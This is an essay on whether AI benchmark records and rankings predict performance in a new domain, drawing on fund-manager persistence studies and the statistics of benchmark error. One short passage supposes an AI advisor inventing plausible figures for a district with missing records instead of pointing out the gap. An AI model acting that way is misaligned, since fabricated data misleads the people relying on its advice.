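# Does Past Evaluation Performance Predict Which AI System to Trust in a New Domain?

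## What it means for a record to predict

Organizations that buy AI usually choose a system by its evaluation record, meaning the scores and ranks it has earned on past tests and in past use. Many of those ranks come from public leaderboards. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) notes that these leaderboards inform what organizations buy. Often the buyer wants the system for a different kind of work from the one the record covers.

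Suppose a water company wants an AI advisor to help decide which of its old pipes to replace first. Of the three it can choose from, one has excellent scores in mathematics and programming, one is popular with law firms, and one does fairly well at everything. Nobody has tried any of them on water pipes, and the company wants to know how far their records can guide its choice. It would be buying a *system*, which consists of a *model* (the trained AI itself) and a *scaffold* (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act). Pipe replacement is a *domain*, a field of work with its own tasks, data and standard of success.

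### Which is best, and is the best good enough?

The company needs to know which of the three systems would give the best advice and whether that advice would be good enough to act on. A ranking is enough to answer the first question, but the second requires an absolute score, measured against a standard that doesn't depend on which other systems are being compared.

The research group Epoch AI encountered this difference when it gave AI models tasks that its own staff regularly do and judged the results by the standard it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Those two ranked highest on Epoch's general index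 of AI capability, but none of the six met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues give part of the reason. Benchmarks, the standardized tests behind most leaderboards, often compare new AI with older AI rather than with people, so ranking first on one doesn't show whether anyone should rely on the model.

Models can also keep their ranking under new conditions while their accuracy drops. The best-known case comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to rank image-recognition models. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set in 2019, following the original collection method, and ran well-known models on the new pictures. The models did about 11% to 14% worse but finished in the same order. Accuracy also dropped sharply on other new image collections, while the ranking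 stayed stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how often a model will be wrong.

Language models behave similarly when someone rewords the questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had an AI write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, a test spanning 57 school and professional subjects, 28 of the models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking barely changed. This gives the water company some reason to trust its ranking of the models, but no reason to expect them to score as well in use, since its engineers will not phrase their questions the way a benchmark does.

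Sometimes the ranking is unreliable and even the best model predicts poorly. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how American fifteen-year-olds were doing, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. The best model for school grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When analysts redrew the test sample at random, a different model came top in more than half of the draws, so there was little reason to think the winner better than the runner-up.

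### What can change between the record and the job

A record may not predict performance if the task, the model version or the conditions of use change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's capability index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. A buyer who chose the overall leader for programming would therefore have chosen the weaker model. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, and the scores apply only to the version tested. The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test, with another scaffold, messier files, vaguer requests, or a difference in whether staff check the advice. *Deployment shift* is the general name for any gap between test conditions and conditions of use.

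Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from a score to a decision into steps, each with its own conditions. A score on one set of questions predicts scores on similar questions only if the questions were absent from the model's training data, drawn fairly and sufficient in number. It predicts scores on other tests only if performance holds up when the problems and the data change. Test scores predict performance on the real task only if the tests capture what matters in it, and a test of engineering knowledge may well leave out leak histories with half the entries missing. Even if the company knew exactly how well each system chooses pipes, it would still have to ask whether acting on the advice serves its purpose, treats its districts fairly and does no wider damage. They borrow an image from Kane's work on educational testing, in which the steps are spans of a bridge and one failed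 span can be enough to cut off the conclusion, however sound the others are.

All of this concerns ability, or what a system can do. *Conduct* is how it behaves when it could cheat, deceive or overstep. Suppose the records for one district are missing. An advisor with every skill the job needs might point out the gap, or it might make up plausible figures. Scores for engineering knowledge don't show which it will do, so the company needs separate evidence of the advisor's conduct.

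### How to measure agreement between two rankings

*Persistence* is the tendency of those ranked high in one period or setting to rank high in the next. Economists have looked for it among fund managers for decades. The usual measure is a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 when the ranking is reversed to 1 when it is identical.

Five models are enough to show how it works. Say an old test ranked them A, B, C, D, E, and in a new domain they finish B, A, C, E, D. Five models make ten pairs. Eight of the pairs keep their order, and two flip: A with B, and D with E. Kendall's tau, the simplest rank correlation, is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that flip, divided by the total:

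tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

One can run this backwards. If a share *s* of the pairs keeps its order, then 1 − *s* flips, and tau = *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1. Hence

share of pairs that keep their order = (1 + tau) / 2

which gives 0.8 here, the eight pairs out of ten. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation in *Signal and Noise*, a study of how far rankings of small models forecast rankings of large ones. It holds exactly only when no two models tie. The conversion is worth doing every time, because a tau of 0.6 looks middling until one sees that it means four pairs in five. A tau of zero means half the pairs, which is what a coin would achieve.

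Another common measure, Spearman's rho, is based on how many places each model moves, and a few big moves lower it more than many small ones. For these same two rankings, rho is 0.8. Comparing a tau from one study with a rho from another would therefore be misleading, and the pair conversion works only for tau.

Neither measure shows whether the top-ranked model stayed first. In the example, A fell to second, so a buyer who trusted the old ranking would have chosen the second-best model. If the new order had been A, C, B, E, D, two pairs would still have flipped and tau would still have been 0.6, but the buyer would have chosen the best model.

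When Lunardi and colleagues reworded their questions, tau stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order. In one test from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, 15 models summarized European legal texts under three wordings of the instructions. Tau averaged 0.683, so about 17 of the 105 pairs changed order between one wording and another. The changes were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, while the strong and weak groups stayed separate. *MÖVE* recommends reading such ranks as broad tiers.

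That advice has a drawback for a buyer, because a shortlist usually consists of models from the same tier. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) shows that many close pairs can reverse even when tau is high. One analysis kept only half the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. Tau between the old and new rankings was 0.924, so about 96% of all pairs kept their order. But among pairs from different companies that had started within one percentage point of each other, 47% reversed. That figure probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change to the test, because the selection of questions took account of which ones favour particular model families, and it reversed far more of these close pairs than a random selection did. Still, if the water company's three candidates are close rivals, a high tau for the whole leaderboard should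 not reassure it much about the order of those three.

### Reliability and predictive validity

In psychological testing, *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between test takers rather than chance or test conditions. *Bias and precision in true-score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. Each observed score is a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average the test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores. If the variance of a group's scores is 100 and lasting differences account for 80 of it, reliability is 0.8.

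*Predictive validity* is how well results on a test forecast results in the setting that matters. A test can be reliable and still have no predictive validity. For example, a quiz on the chemistry of pipe materials might rank the three advisors in the same order every time the company runs it. If choosing pipes depends on weighing repair costs against leak histories, the quiz may be measuring a real, lasting difference between the advisors that has no bearing on the job. Repeating the quiz or adding similar questions would then make the company more certain of the ranking, but wouldn't help it predict which advisor will choose pipes best.

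Lunardi and colleagues found a crude version of this among individual models. Among those with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), models that gave the same answer however a question was reworded tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Several of the weakest had identical scores averaging 24% on four-option questions, about what a model would get by always choosing the same option. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Consistency of answers is not quite reliability in the technical sense, which concerns differences between test takers, but in both cases a steady result need not be useful. Some reliability is still necessary for predictive validity, because a score that is mostly chance cannot forecast anything well.

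In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) define predictive validity for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, as the correlation between the agents' ranks on a test and their ranks outside it. They suggest checking it under progressively harsher shifts: scenarios held back from the same benchmark, then a different type of equipment (for example, whether a ranking on chillers holds for hydraulic pumps), then requests reworded or padded with irrelevant detail. They would also like leaderboards to rank systems by predictive validity, but a correlation describes a whole ranking, not any one system in it. To score individual systems, they propose a formula that starts from a system's average score and deducts for unstable ranks and uneven results, but they have not yet fitted its weights.

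Patel and colleagues' main evidence is an industrial maintenance contest with 149 teams, which compared a public leaderboard with a hidden evaluation. In the planning track, with 20 teams in the comparison, Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.69, so the order again largely carried over, even though scores fell by 11.3 points on average. In the execution track rho was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45, which rules out very little. Patel and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive in one place, but elsewhere they conclude that aggregate scores do not predict what an operator would see in deployment. The planning result does not fit such an unqualified conclusion, and the hidden evaluation was itself a test, not a deployment. They also cite the rebuilt ImageNet as a case of ranks falling under a modest shift, but accuracy fell there,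 not ranks.

Few people have measured predictive validity. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), which examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, finds that developers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes those benchmarks are supposed to stand for. Documented cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often benchmarks mislead. Even the more modest question of construct validity, whether a test measures what it is named after, often goes unexamined. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way. Bean and colleagues give a higher figure in a review that Zhu cites, where 53.4% of 445 benchmarks met the low bar of coming with some evidence of construct validity.

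### Regression to the mean

Suppose the test is a perfectly relevant one. Its top scores will still tend to be too high. An observed score contains an error, and models with high scores are more likely than others to have had an error in their favour. On a second test the luck does not repeat, and the scores drift back towards the average. This is *regression to the mean*, and picking the highest of many scores makes a buyer especially exposed to it, a problem known as the winner's curse. The correction needs only the group's average and the test's reliability:

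expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

*Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) gives an example that applies directly to AI models. A group averages 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.5, and one candidate scores 70. The candidate's expected true score is 50 + 0.5 × (70 − 50) = 60, so half of the 20-point lead over the average was probably luck. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected true score would be 68.

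If every candidate took the same test and belongs to the same group, this correction moves every score towards the average by the same proportion, so it changes the scores but not the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if the candidate with 70 took a short test with a reliability of 0.5, and a rival scored 66 on a long test with a reliability of 0.9, the rival moves ahead, with an expected true score of 64.4 against 60.

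The formula's result depends on the group one picks, as van der Ark and colleagues point out, and the choice is not always obvious. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* simulates two groups of test takers, one stronger on average than the other. Among test takers with nearly the same observed scores, between 48 and 52, those from the stronger group have higher true scores on average. By that logic, if two advisors have equal scores and one comes from a supplier whose models usually do well, the company should expect more of that one, provided it makes sense to treat a supplier's models as a group. The formula is also more accurate than the raw score on average, but it tends to be less accurate for a truly exceptional candidate, because it marks down real excellence along with luck.

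An estimate based on a test's reliability predicts how a system would do on a repeat of the same test. For a new domain, the estimate has to use the correlation between the test and the new work instead, which will usually be lower. If that correlation is 0.3, a system that scored two standard deviations above average on the test should score about 0.6 standard deviations above average on water pipes. It would still be the company's best choice of the three, but by a much smaller margin. To predict how well it would actually do, the company would also need to know how well the average system does on water pipes. None of the three records includes that figure, because nobody has tried a system on water pipes yet.

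## Whether past returns identify good fund managers

A saver who picks an investment fund by its past returns has much the same problem as a company that picks an AI system by its past scores. A mutual fund pools many people's savings and pays a manager to choose shares for them. The saver's problem is easier to study because fund returns are public, and economists have been checking since the 1960s whether the funds with the best returns one year do well again the next.

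### Do last year's winners win again?

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, followed 1,892 stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third or so that had closed by the end. Funds tend to close after poor returns, so a database of only surviving funds omits many of the worst records.

On January 1 each year, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their return over the previous year, then tracked each group for the next twelve months. The top group beat the bottom group by about 24 percentage points in the year used for sorting and by about 8 in the year after. Regression to the mean would lead us to expect the gap to shrink, but 8 points a year is still a large difference in returns. If it came from skill, investors would benefit from buying the previous year's top funds.

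Most of the 8-point gap came from the kinds of shares the funds happened to hold. Carhart compared each group with simple mechanical portfolios, such as one that buys shares in small companies and sells shares in large ones. The most important of these tracked *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. Together the mechanical portfolios accounted for 4.6 of the 8 points, with momentum alone accounting for nearly 4. Differences in fees accounted for another 0.7 points and trading costs for about 1.

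Carhart concluded that the winning funds had mostly ended up with last year's rising shares by accident and then kept them. Managers who bought such shares on purpose might deserve some credit, but the funds whose returns moved most closely with momentum earned no more than the others after costs. More than 80% of the top group changed from one year to the next, compared with the 90% expected by chance, and most of the group's advantage was gone after a year.

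That leaves 1.7 points unexplained, nearly all of which come from the worst funds. The gap between the first and ninth groups was 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 of it. Funds in the tenth and worst group charged 1.92% a year on average, while no other group averaged more than 1.22%, and they lagged by about twice what their fees and estimated trading costs could account for. Past returns were therefore fairly useful for avoiding bad funds but of little use for picking good ones.

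Even this limited persistence did not last. Choi and Zhao (2021) repeated the analysis in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample* and found the same pattern for 1963 to 1993, but no significant persistence for 1994 to 2018. Since they could reproduce the original result, the change probably lies in the markets rather than the method. An investor who read Carhart in 1997 and bought last year's winners for their momentum would have been relying on a pattern that did not continue.

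### The S&P count for 2025

*U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, gives more recent figures from an annual count by S&P Dow Jones Indices. In 2021, 334 funds that invest in large American companies finished in the top half of their category. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed there in each of the next four years. If every fund had a 50% chance of finishing in the top half each year, about 21 (6.25%) would have stayed. Ganti and colleagues take the result as evidence that success tends to come from luck.

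The same kind of count gives a very different result over a shorter period. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% were also in the top half in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance.

The yearly figures help to reconcile the two. Of the 334 funds from 2021, 196 repeated their success in 2022, but only 23 did so again in 2023. Of those 23, 15 kept succeeding through 2025, compared with about 6 expected by chance. So most of the winners dropped out in 2023, and in the other years winners repeated more often than chance would suggest.

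Three-year returns show an even stranger reversal. Among large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023 to 2025, compared with only 6% of the previous top quarter. Chance alone would put about 25% of each group there. Funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, so a likely explanation is that the market favoured one kind of share in the first period and another in the second. Ganti and colleagues do not test this, but it would fit with Carhart's findings on momentum. Because funds move together, the difference between 15 funds and 21 is also weak evidence. Even 334 independent funds would produce a count of 15 or fewer by chance about one time in nine, and these funds are far from independent.

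Results also differ by type of fund. Among high-yield bond funds, which buy the debt of riskier companies, 18 of the 38 in the top quarter for 2016 to 2020 were also in the top quarter for the next five years. Among small-company share funds, 3 of the 113 in the top quarter repeated it over the same years.

Poor performance persisted more consistently than good performance. Of all American share funds in the bottom quarter for 2016 to 2020, 23% merged or closed within the following five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter.

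S&P sells indices, and index funds compete with the managers in this count, so the company has a commercial interest in finding that managers' success doesn't last. The data come from a University of Chicago database that keeps closed funds, and the tables include the results that point the other way. S&P's commercial interest may have influenced the emphasis more than the data. The 4.5% figure is featured on the opening page and has its own chart, while the 49% figure appears in a list on the next page.

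### A hundred years of returns

A manager can be skilled and still have a record that looks like luck. Suppose one beats the market by 1 percentage point a year on average, and that in any single year luck moves the result up or down by about 5 points (its standard deviation). The usual test is the t-statistic, which divides the average edge by the uncertainty in that average:

t = edge / (noise / √years)

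Researchers commonly ask for a t of at least 2, which a manager with no skill would reach about one time in 44. Solving for the number of years gives

years = (2 × noise / edge)² = (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100

Because the ratio is squared, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In a table published by IFA, an investment firm, the same 1-point edge takes 64 years to show with noise of 4 points and 144 years with noise of 6. An article on Advisor.ca treats 6 points as typical of American share funds and assumes a larger edge of 2 points, which takes 36 years to show. The article notes that the manager has probably retired by then. In an example from the economist Kenneth French, recounted by Price Action Lab, a manager who has an edge of 5 points and is as volatile as the market itself, with noise of 20, needs 64 years.

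A hundred years is an optimistic estimate, because managers with a 1-point edge would then have a t-statistic of 2 on average, and about half of them would still fall below 2. For a manager to have an 80% chance of reaching 2, the record would have to be about 200 years long, with the edge unchanged throughout.

If managers' true edges also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of true edges is 1. The variance of one year's luck is 25, so the reliability of a single year's return is 1 / (1 + 25), or about 0.04. Ten years of returns raise it to 0.29, and it takes 25 years to reach 0.5. A manager who beat the average by 10 points last year should expect to beat it by about 0.4 points this year. Rankings of such managers would look almost random from year to year, even though some are better than others.

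Carhart's study pools hundreds of funds over three decades, so it can detect a weak tendency across the whole group even though no individual record is long enough to prove anything. Its results are hard to reconcile with large, lasting differences in what managers earn for their investors after costs, but noise could easily hide small differences.

### How skill can exist without persistence

Large differences in skill could also go undetected. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, built a model in which managers differ a good deal in skill and investors behave sensibly, yet past returns don't predict future returns.

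It relies on the fact that investment skill gets harder to use as the sum of money grows. A manager with a few million dollars can buy a neglected share without anyone noticing. With a few billion, the purchase itself pushes the price up, and the manager soon runs out of good ideas. In the model, the return an investor gets above a passive alternative of equal risk is

investor's excess return = manager's edge − cost per dollar − fee

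where the cost per dollar rises with the size of the fund. Nobody knows a manager's edge for certain, but everyone can estimate it from past returns. When a fund does well, investors raise their estimate and put in more money. They stop when the fund has become so large that they expect no excess return from it. After a bad year they take money out, and the fund shrinks until it is worth holding again or closes.

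Suppose investors think a manager can beat the market by 6.5 percentage points on the first dollar, and the fee is 1.5 points. The fund will grow until its costs offset the other 5 points. After a good year, investors raise their estimate to 7.5 points and add money until costs offset 6. If the cost per dollar rises in proportion to size, the fund is now a fifth larger. An investor who arrives after the good year expects an excess return of zero, as before. The reward for skill goes to the manager, who collects the fee on a larger sum.

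In this model, past returns carry information about skill, but they stop predicting future returns because investors have already acted on that information. Berk and Green point out that this undermines the common inference, which Ganti and colleagues draw, that managers lack skill if their returns don't persist. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at how returns change as funds grow, as well as whether the best-performing funds continue to outperform.

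Berk and Green adjusted the model until it roughly matched how long real funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. With those settings, about 80% of managers are skilled enough to earn back their fees on the first dollar they invest. That figure depends on the model being right and on a fit that they describe as made by eye, so it is consistent with the data but has not been observed directly.

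Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles cases where investment returns themselves push a fund away from its best size, and offers an alternative in which investors learn whether managers really have the skill they profess. The continued losses of Carhart's worst funds also fit the model poorly. Those losses should not have continued if investors always withdrew money until a fund was worth holding again, so some investors evidently stayed too long.

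### Professionals who hire and fire by past returns

Pension funds, universities and foundations have more expertise than ordinary savers, and they often use consultants to help choose the outside managers who invest much of their money. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 of these institutions between 1994 and 2003. The institutions hired managers who had recently beaten the market by a wide margin, but the excess returns stopped after the hiring. They fired managers for various reasons, including poor returns, but would have done about as well if they had kept them.

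LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives the figures from a 2006 draft of the study. Managers of American shares beat their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% in the three years before an institution hired them, and by 0.7% in the three years after. Managers fired for poor returns beat their benchmarks by 4.3% over the next three years, working for other clients. Regression to the mean would produce both changes.

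In the draft, managers of foreign shares were an exception. They had beaten their benchmarks by 15.5% before they were hired and still beat them by 9.8% afterwards. Either some of them were skilled and new money had not yet eroded their excess returns, or the benchmarks were too easy to beat.

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the institutions had better options, because it leaves out the managers they passed over. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) covers 5,245 decisions by American institutions between 2002 and 2017, and compares the manager chosen in each with the others who offered the same kind of investment at the time. Past returns influenced the choice. A manager whose past returns ranked three quarters of the way up the group was about 29% more likely to be hired than one ranked a quarter of the way up. Personal connections mattered about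 as much.

Over the next three years, the managers who were hired trailed those who were not by a total of 0.93%. Public pension funds account for the whole shortfall. The other institutions did no better or worse than if they had chosen at random from the list. Both groups had put a lot of effort into the search, and their questionnaires, site visits and presentations from finalists gave them far more information than a table of past returns.

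### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

If AI systems were like fund managers, the water company could ignore their records and choose the cheapest. In several respects they are not.

Luck is a much smaller obstacle in comparing AI models than in comparing fund managers, at least for an evaluator willing to pay for enough test questions. The formula for years also works for questions. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and another 71%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The difference between their results on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.64, so a t of 2 takes (2 × 0.64 / 0.01)² questions, or roughly 17,000. An evaluator can run that many in a day, rather than waiting a century.

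Berk and Green's mechanism also mostly fails to apply. A fund manager's best ideas run out as investors add money, but an AI model can give a thousand water companies advice as good as it gives one. Wide use could make the advice less valuable where users compete for the same prize. If every construction firm bidding for a contract uses the same model to set its price, the model cannot give them all an advantage. A supplier can also charge more for a model with an excellent record, much as a successful manager collects fees on a larger fund. The buyer would then get less of a bargain, but the advice would be as good as before.

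Both of these differences make an AI system's record more informative than a fund manager's, but two others make it less so. A manager with a twenty-year record is the same person throughout, whereas suppliers replace AI models within months. Developers can also train a model to do well on a popular test, which managers can't do with future share prices.

Carhart's habit of asking where a good record came from does seem to carry over to AI. His winning funds looked skilled because they held shares that were rising at the time. Similarly, a model can top a general index because the index gives a lot of weight to something the model happens to do well. GPT-6 Astra, which led Epoch's overall index but not in software engineering, is a mild case. The buyer has to find out which abilities the index weights heavily and whether the new job depends on them.

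### Does it help that an algorithm stays the same?

Dhar (2019), in *A Money Manager's Past Performance Matters More Than Ever*, argues that the familiar warning about past performance rests on the assumption that managers are people, who use judgement, change their approach and can't fully explain it. Their past returns may therefore reflect methods they no longer use. If an algorithm takes in similar information but always follows one well-defined process, Dhar says, someone who watches both for long enough will learn more from the algorithm's record. Its results under various market conditions should show what to expect when similar conditions return.

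A fixed process makes old evidence easier to use, since all of it concerns the same process, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck. If an algorithm has a 1-point edge and 5 points of noise, it would still take a hundred years of returns to distinguish the edge from luck. Other investors can also find the same opportunities and trade them away, so the algorithm's returns can fall even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

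The condition about similar circumstances matters even more for a buyer of AI, because a system's record does not cover the new domain where a company wants to use it. A system built on a language model is also often less fixed than the algorithm Dhar has in mind. Its supplier may update the model, its owner may change the scaffold, and the same request can produce different answers on different days. A company comes closest to meeting his conditions if it freezes the model and the scaffold and keeps giving the system the same kind of work.

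### Forecasters, whose accuracy does persist

Some human track records are more informative than those of fund managers. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a particular leader leaving office by a certain date. The organizers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which penalized confident mistakes the most.

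In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between individuals' accuracy in one year and their accuracy in the next. Given that correlation, we would expect a forecaster who was two standard deviations above average one year to be about 1.3 above average the next. The project called the top 2% each year superforecasters, and about 70% of them kept that status a year later, compared with the 2% expected by luck alone.

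The 70% probably overstates how much of this was individual talent. The organizers put the superforecasters into teams with one another, which may have helped them stay on top. Still, these results differ greatly from those for funds, for two reasons. Forecasters answered many separate questions a year, so good and bad luck had more chance to cancel out. Their accuracy also didn't suffer when other people made the same forecast, whereas an investor who spots a cheap share gains little if everyone else has spotted it too.

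An AI model taking a test is more like a forecaster than a fund manager in both respects. It answers many questions, and popularity doesn't make its answers worse. This is some reason to expect AI rankings to persist better than fund rankings when the work stays the same. The tournaments don't show what happens when the work changes, because the forecasters faced broadly the same kind of question each year.

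### AI models that trade money

In one kind of contest, AI models invest money as fund managers do. *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reviews two seasons of Alpha Arena, which is run by the American AI laboratory Nof1. Nof1 gives each of several leading models real money to trade in live markets without human help. The gains and losses are public. The stated aim is to observe how the models behave when real money is at stake, rather than to promote a trading tool.

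As a way of observing behaviour this seems reasonable. One can see whether a model trades constantly, takes large risks or sticks to a plan, and some of those habits may show up within days. Ranking the models by profit is another matter. The first season, in the autumn of 2025, lasted less than three weeks. Turning the earlier formula around gives the edge a trader would need for a t of 2 in a given time:

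edge / noise = 2 / √years

For three weeks, about 0.058 of a year, the required ratio is 8.3. A model whose returns vary by 60 points a year through luck would need an edge of roughly 500 points a year to stand out. Three months would lower the required ratio to 4, and a full year would lower it to 2. The manager in French's example had a ratio of 0.25. Alpha Arena has not run nearly long enough to reveal skill of any ordinary size, and one model will finish first every season even if none of them has any skill.

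Nof1 can't easily fix this by repeating the test many times, as AI evaluators can elsewhere. Running a thousand copies of each model at once would average out the randomness in the models' decisions, but all the copies would trade through the same few weeks of the same market. If prices happened to rise, every copy of a model inclined to buy would look skilled. Testing on old prices would add more weeks, but a model's training data may include information about those weeks. And if a model did turn out to have a real edge, other traders could use the same model, and Berk and Green's mechanism would start to erode that edge.

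## How much of a top score is luck

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source software projects. A system gets a point for each problem it fixes. If the test's makers had chosen 500 other problems of the same kind, every system would have scored a little differently, and a different one might have come first.

### The error in a single score

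Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless imaginary supply of similar questions. A buyer would like to know what share a system would get right across the whole supply. The test score is an estimate of that share, and its standard error is the typical distance between the two:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For a system that scores 79% on 500 tasks, this gives √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the system's true rate could plausibly be anything from 75.4% to 82.6%. Because of the square root, a test needs four times as many questions to halve the error.

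Many tests have fewer independent questions than they seem to. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this overlap, the standard error on real results nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled.

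Some of the error comes from the model rather than the questions, since a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two sources separately and found that when two models take the same test, variation between attempts usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. An evaluator can reduce that noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, averaging and comparing the models question by question lowers the smallest statistically significant lead from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

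Comparing question by question helps because models tend to find the same questions hard. A test that happens to contain many hard questions lowers everyone's score, and this shared bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For two models with similar scores,

standard error of the lead = standard error of one score × √(2 × (1 − r))

where r is the correlation between their results across questions. If their results were unrelated, the standard error of a lead on SWE-bench Verified would be 2.6 points. Wang finds that on many tests it is about the same as the standard error of one score, here 1.8 points, which implies an r of about 0.5. A lead then has to reach about 3.6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The same correlation would halve the 17,000 or so questions needed to tell a 70% model from a 71% model whose mistakes are unrelated.

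### Why the winner's score is too high

The winner's curse, the overstatement of a top score, is largest when many systems compete and are close in ability. If ten systems are equally able and their errors are independent, the winner is the luckiest one. A standard statistical table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*, puts the largest of ten such errors at 1.54 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 1.8 points, that is 2.8 points. If all ten systems truly fix 79% of problems, the winner will therefore score about 81.8% on average. The average largest error grows slowly as more systems enter, to 1.87 standard errors for 20 systems and 2.00 for 27.

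Shared errors reduce the overstatement. If the same problems defeat all ten systems, part of each system's error is common to all of them, and a common error cannot lift one system above another. Only the rest affects who wins:

expected overstatement for ten equal systems = 1.54 × standard error × √(1 − r)

With an r of 0.5, the winner's score is about 2.0 points too high instead of 2.8.

Real differences in ability further reduce the luck in a top score. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their earlier paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options whose values the chooser can only estimate. When the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.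 At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a mistake in the simulation, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly than that paper suggested.

When two models are almost equally good, the winning score overstates the winner's ability by more than a buyer would lose by choosing the worse model. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models that truly solve 50.0% and 50.5% of tasks. On a test of 500 tasks, the worse model wins about 43% of the time, but a buyer who picks it loses only half a percentage point of performance. The winning score averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's true success rate. This overstatement matters most when a buyer needs to know whether the best system is good enough, because a company that requires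 a success rate of 80% could easily approve a system that falls short.

### Estimating the luck in a real leaderboard

Nobody knows the true abilities of the systems on a real leaderboard, so the overstatement has to come from the results themselves. Xu and colleagues estimate it by holding the contest again and again on random selections of its own tasks:

1. Draw *m* tasks at random from the *N* in the benchmark, allowing repeats. For SWE-bench Verified, *N* is 500 and *m* is 268.
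2. Score every system on the drawn tasks and rank them all again.
3. Take whichever system comes first in this draw, and subtract its original score on all 500 tasks from its score in the draw.
4. Do this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), here 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks involve more luck than scores on 500.

The original score stands in for the system's true ability, so the average excess over it measures how much luck it takes to win. The same procedure works for second place, third place and so on:

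correction for rank k = √(m / N) × average of (score in the draw − original score)

where the average covers whichever system ranks k-th in each draw. Every system faces the same drawn tasks, so the procedure takes account of shared errors without anyone having to estimate r.

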